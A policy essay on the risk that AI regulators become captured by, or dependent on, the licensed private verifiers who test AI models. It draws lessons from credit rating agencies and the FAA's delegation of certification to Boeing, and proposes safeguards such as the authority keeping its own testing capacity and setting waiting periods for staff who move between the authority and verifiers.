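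These steps are easy to skip, as the use of a letter from 1892 shows. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

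Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing scheme for AI verifiers costs $20 million a year and could prevent $100 million of harm. If lobbying halves the benefit, the public still gains $30 million, so the capture is weak and the scheme needs repair. If lobbying cuts the benefit to $10 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no scheme or a completely new one. Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules to keep out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think an industry can also capture an authority by getting it to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them, which they call "corrosive capture".

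A verifier can have power over the authority even if it is entirely independent of developers. If only one organisation can test for a certain danger, the authority has to accept its methods and prices, since revoking its licence would end the testing. Verifiers and developers may also want the same thing, such as a cheap test that nearly everyone passes, and the authority then hears the same advice from two groups that are supposed to check each other. This differs from a developer capturing its own verifier and distorting its report, as polluting plants did in Gujarat, which the state may know nothing about. The remedy in Gujarat was to change who chose and paid the auditor, but that does little to reduce a verifier's power over the authority.

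### How an authority comes to depend on verifiers

Regulators often start to depend on private verifiers because they lack expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from those who have it, and that in AI those are the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A licensed verifier may be a better adviser than a developer. But if the verifier does all the testing, engineers who like testing will work there, and eventually nobody at the regulator will be able to tell a good report from a bad one.

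An authority can also make the law depend on a private verifier's verdict. If developers may sell only models that a licensed verifier has passed, they need the certificate whether or not it is useful evidence of safety, so a verifier could keep its customers even if its work got worse.

People who move between the authority and the verifiers may carry loyalties with them. An official who hopes for a job at a verifier has a reason not to annoy it. Even an official with no such hopes may adopt the industry's way of thinking without noticing, because people who share a career tend to share assumptions. Carpenter and Moss accept that this "cultural capture" can happen, but count it as capture only if companies set out to cause it and the public was harmed.

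Finally, the verifiers may write the standard. An authority will naturally ask them to draft it because they know the most about testing, and they may sincerely believe that the best test is the one they already sell.

### Ratings with the force of law

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale with AAA at the top. John Moody began publishing such ratings in 1909. Investors bought his manuals, so he had little reason to rate borrowers too generously. Around 1970 the rating agencies began to charge borrowers instead, possibly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the manuals. The new fees created a conflict of interest, but they also paid for expertise. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of the agencies' legal status, Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935. By 1995 it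 had 560 analysts and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) had 800.

Credit ratings had meanwhile acquired legal weight. In the 1930s American bank regulators told banks to hold only bonds that the agencies rated highly, and regulators of insurers and pension funds later set similar rules. The Mercatus Center writes that regulators had "endowed third-party safety judgments with the force of law".

In 1975 the SEC extended the regulatory use of credit ratings to brokers, who must hold enough capital to survive losses. Suppose a broker owns $100 million of bonds. In a simplified version of the rule, the SEC counts them as $95 million if "nationally recognized" agencies rate them highly and as $85 million if not. A high rating therefore reduces the other capital the broker needs by $10 million, which saves it $1 million a year if capital costs 10 per cent. The broker will pay more for highly rated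 bonds even if it thinks the ratings are uninformative, so borrowers will pay for the ratings. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were selling a "regulatory license" and could prosper even as their ratings became less informative.

*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* uses archives to show that SEC staff privately doubted the reliability of credit ratings, recommended using market prices, and argued over whether the SEC should endorse agencies paid by borrowers. The SEC endorsed them anyway, and in 1976 confirmed that the endorsement covered Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It did not publish its criteria for recognising an agency until Congress intervened in 2006. About 150 agencies existed before the financial crisis, but only ten had SEC recognition.

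The agencies gained a great deal from the 1975 rule, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would also require evidence that they worked to get it. A regulator that needs a convenient measure can make itself dependent on the firms that supply one, even if nobody presses it to.

The rule may have made ratings less reliable. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* finds that companies with the same rating were more likely to default if they had received it after the SEC's action. Companies that started at Baa, just above the "speculative" grades, were 19 per cent more likely to fall into those grades if they were rated after the action. The paper attributes this to the agencies' new market power. But who paid for ratings had also changed only a few years earlier, so it is hard to be sure how much each change contributed.

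The worst failure came with mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers, with the lowest layers absorbing losses first. A rating agency decided how thick those lower layers had to be for the top layer to be rated AAA. Suppose the pool is worth $1 billion. An agency that demands a 20 per cent cushion lets the bank sell $800 million of AAA bonds, while one that accepts 15 per cent lets it sell $850 million. AAA bonds sold for more than the lower layers, so the bank had a reason to choose the second agency. If losses reach 18 per cent, holders of the AAA bonds rated by the second agency lose $30 million, while holders of those rated by the stricter agency would have lost nothing.

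Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of the credit rating agency Moody's, told his board in a 2007 presentation that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends," according to Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and that investors who already owned the bonds did not want downgrades. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* recounts that the US government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007. S&P settled two years later.

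In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to take credit ratings out of their rules. The SEC removed them from the brokers' capital rule but needed another way to judge bonds, so it now largely lets brokers assess credit risk themselves under written procedures. This replaces reliance on rating agencies with reliance on the regulated companies, which is not obviously safer. During the 2020 pandemic, the Federal Reserve still used the big agencies' ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy. Moody's, S&P and Fitch continue to have about 85 per cent of the market.

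### What a third competitor did to ratings

Many officials hoped that competition would improve the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether it did by following Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

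Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely correlated with the interest that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one calculation, when competition was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times when competition was high.

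Company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This counts against the explanation that defaults there were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to competition. The bonds Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, so Fitch had not simply attracted the safest borrowers.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra $20 million by inflating ratings, with a 5 per cent chance that exposure destroys its business. If its future profits are worth $500 million, the expected loss is $25 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival reduces those profits to $300 million, the expected loss falls to $15 million, which is less than the agency would gain by inflating ratings.

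Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they used the same measure of competition but controlled for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings, finds that regulatory pressure on the agencies weakens any tendency to inflate ratings, so competition may do less damage when a public authority oversees them.

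This evidence is a warning about plans for AI such as Ball's and Fathom's, in which licensed verifiers compete and developers choose among them. A single verifier would not necessarily be better, because an authority could hardly dismiss the only one. Who assigns the work matters more than how many verifiers there are. Competition could raise quality if the state assigned the work and gave more of it to the most accurate verifiers. If developers assign it, AI verifiers may be even more tempted than rating agencies to be lenient, because a default exposes a bad bond rating within a few years, while a bad verdict on a model's catastrophic risks may never be discovered.

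### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets units inside manufacturers do part of its work on its behalf, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported, when Boeing's unit began work in 2009, that Boeing employees would oversee tests and certify new designs, while a new FAA office would review their reports and audit their inspections. Unlike embedded evaluators, the people acting for the FAA were the company's own employees.

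The FAA used Boeing employees as verifiers because they had good access and knew the aircraft well. But Boeing paid them, and in a 2016 company survey that a congressional committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots must learn did not know this, and the pilots' manual omitted the software. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short because it had promised one airline a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots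 needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

Delegation was only part of the problem. The two pilots misled the FAA directly, which they could have tried under any system. The congressional committee found that some of the employees who acted for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. It also found cases in which the FAA's own experts objected to a Boeing design but lacked the authority to prevail when their managers sided with Boeing.

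Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and give these employees advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with the employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose software that can move the aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the certification of certain critical features.

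The FAA had separately taken back the job of issuing the airworthiness certificates that new aircraft need before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Public inspectors did not catch everything either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts, and the FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate.

Boeing has since regained this power. The FAA renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025, and that September the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been allowed to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. Airways stresses that this covers individual aircraft and does not mean Boeing is certifying the designs again.

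AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the July decision followed an eight-month review, which found comparable results from Boeing's process and the FAA's inspections. Having the two certify aircraft in alternate weeks was a sensible way to test a delegate, but it can miss quite large differences. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and the FAA found serious defects in 20 while Boeing's unit, missing half of the defective aircraft, found them in 10. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in 17. Boeing's unit also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so the review shows how the unit performs when it expects to be checked.

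### How much influence AI companies have

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied industry capture of AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Early that year they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts raised agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. They were concerned about capture, but most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

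Most also feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, rather than Stigler's barriers against newcomers. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition. Ball similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He adds that a central AI regulator would attract many other interests that AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. This is a reasonable objection, but the same groups could lobby whichever office licenses the private bodies he prefers.

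The study establishes that companies try to influence policy and have the means to do so. For example, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. It provides less evidence of what the lobbying changed. A senator's senior aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first in the senator's series of AI forums. That is suggestive, but it would not pass Carpenter and Moss's tests. The study's interviews also predate every law that licenses AI verifiers. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

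A developer's support for an audit law is hard to interpret without looking at the changes the developer asks legislators to make. OpenAI backs the outside audits in the federal FRONTIER Act, and may think they are a good idea. But a former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies like laws that codify what they already do, because such laws require little change from them and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

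California's 2026 laws give mixed evidence of capture. The legislature removed most of the protection in court that SB 813 had offered developers, which a captured legislature would be unlikely to do. But it also dropped AB 1405's 12-month wait for auditors who want to join a company they have audited, which helps developers and auditors at the public's expense. The successive drafts don't show who wanted these changes.

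The table separates what has happened in AI from what could follow.

| Route to dependence | What has happened | What remains a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost expertise | California will ask verifiers to propose their own benchmarks | Officials may be unable to reject a weak one |
| Law tied to a private verdict | Illinois requires audits from 2028 | Developers may pay for the certificate and care little about its quality |
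| Movement of staff | Wei and colleagues describe officials who joined AI companies | Officials may go easy on a future employer |
| Verifiers or developers write the standard | METR judged an OpenAI model against OpenAI's own threshold | A state may adopt such thresholds as law |

A few people and organisations already have several roles in the system. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of its staff co-wrote the AAL proposal. Hadfield helped devise both regulatory markets and California's November recommendations. Such overlaps are expected in a young field with few experts, and nobody has shown that they distorted a decision. But they mean a government seeking a second opinion may get it from a colleague of whoever gave the first.

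### The alternative to private verifiers

Supporters of private verification can reply that a state without technical staff is captured by default, because it cannot test a model and has to believe the developer. A private verifier gives it an independent source of information. This dependence is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent, but the argument is still strong, because a state that has to rely on others is better informed with METR's report than with only OpenAI's.

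The reply is weak because it treats the state's ignorance as fixed. A government can hire engineers, and Britain has had a public institute that tests AI models since 2023. Private verifiers may make such hiring look unnecessary, just as rating agencies made it look unnecessary for the SEC to judge bonds itself. It also matters who pays for the expertise. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described government posts that exist only because outside organisations fund them, and one thought that technical staff in congressional offices made the strictest regulation less likely. That could be because engineers spot unworkable ideas, or because engineers paid by industry favour industry.

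### Keeping the power to disagree

An authority needs to be able to repeat a verifier's tests. For AI, this requires legal access to the model, computing power, and a few people who can run an evaluation without the verifier's help. The authority should not tell the verifier in advance which tests it will repeat, because Boeing's alternate weeks show only how a delegate performs when it knows its work is being compared. The experts' objections also need to influence decisions, so an authority could require any manager who overrules them to publish the reasons, with secret details removed.

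The power to withdraw a verifier's licence is of little use unless someone else can do the verifier's work. The FAA could stop Boeing from issuing certificates in 2019 because its own inspectors could take over. Financial regulators had no replacement ready for the rating agencies when their mortgage ratings failed. Suppose a state licenses three AI verifiers, each able to examine four models a month, and developers release ten models a month. If the state revokes one licence, the other two verifiers can examine only eight, and developers will press for the third verifier's return. If the state can examine two models a month itself, it can revoke any one licence without delaying developers.

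Legislators can also limit the legal effect of a private verdict. The SEC's rule gave a high rating an automatic financial value, so the rating was worth buying even when it was wrong. A law could instead require officials to weigh a verifier's report as evidence before they decide, although this is slower and works only if they understand the report. Because AI tests go out of date quickly, the law could also make each reference to a private test expire after, say, two years unless the regulator renews it.

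Verifiers should be able to comment on the standard, but the authority should publish their comments and make the final choice itself. Officials who want to join a verifier should have to wait before they start, and so should verifiers' employees who want to join the authority. The wait makes hiring harder in a field with so few experts, since a person who must wait a year may decide not to work for the government at all. A shorter wait, combined with a longer ban on handling their former employer's cases, would deter fewer experts.
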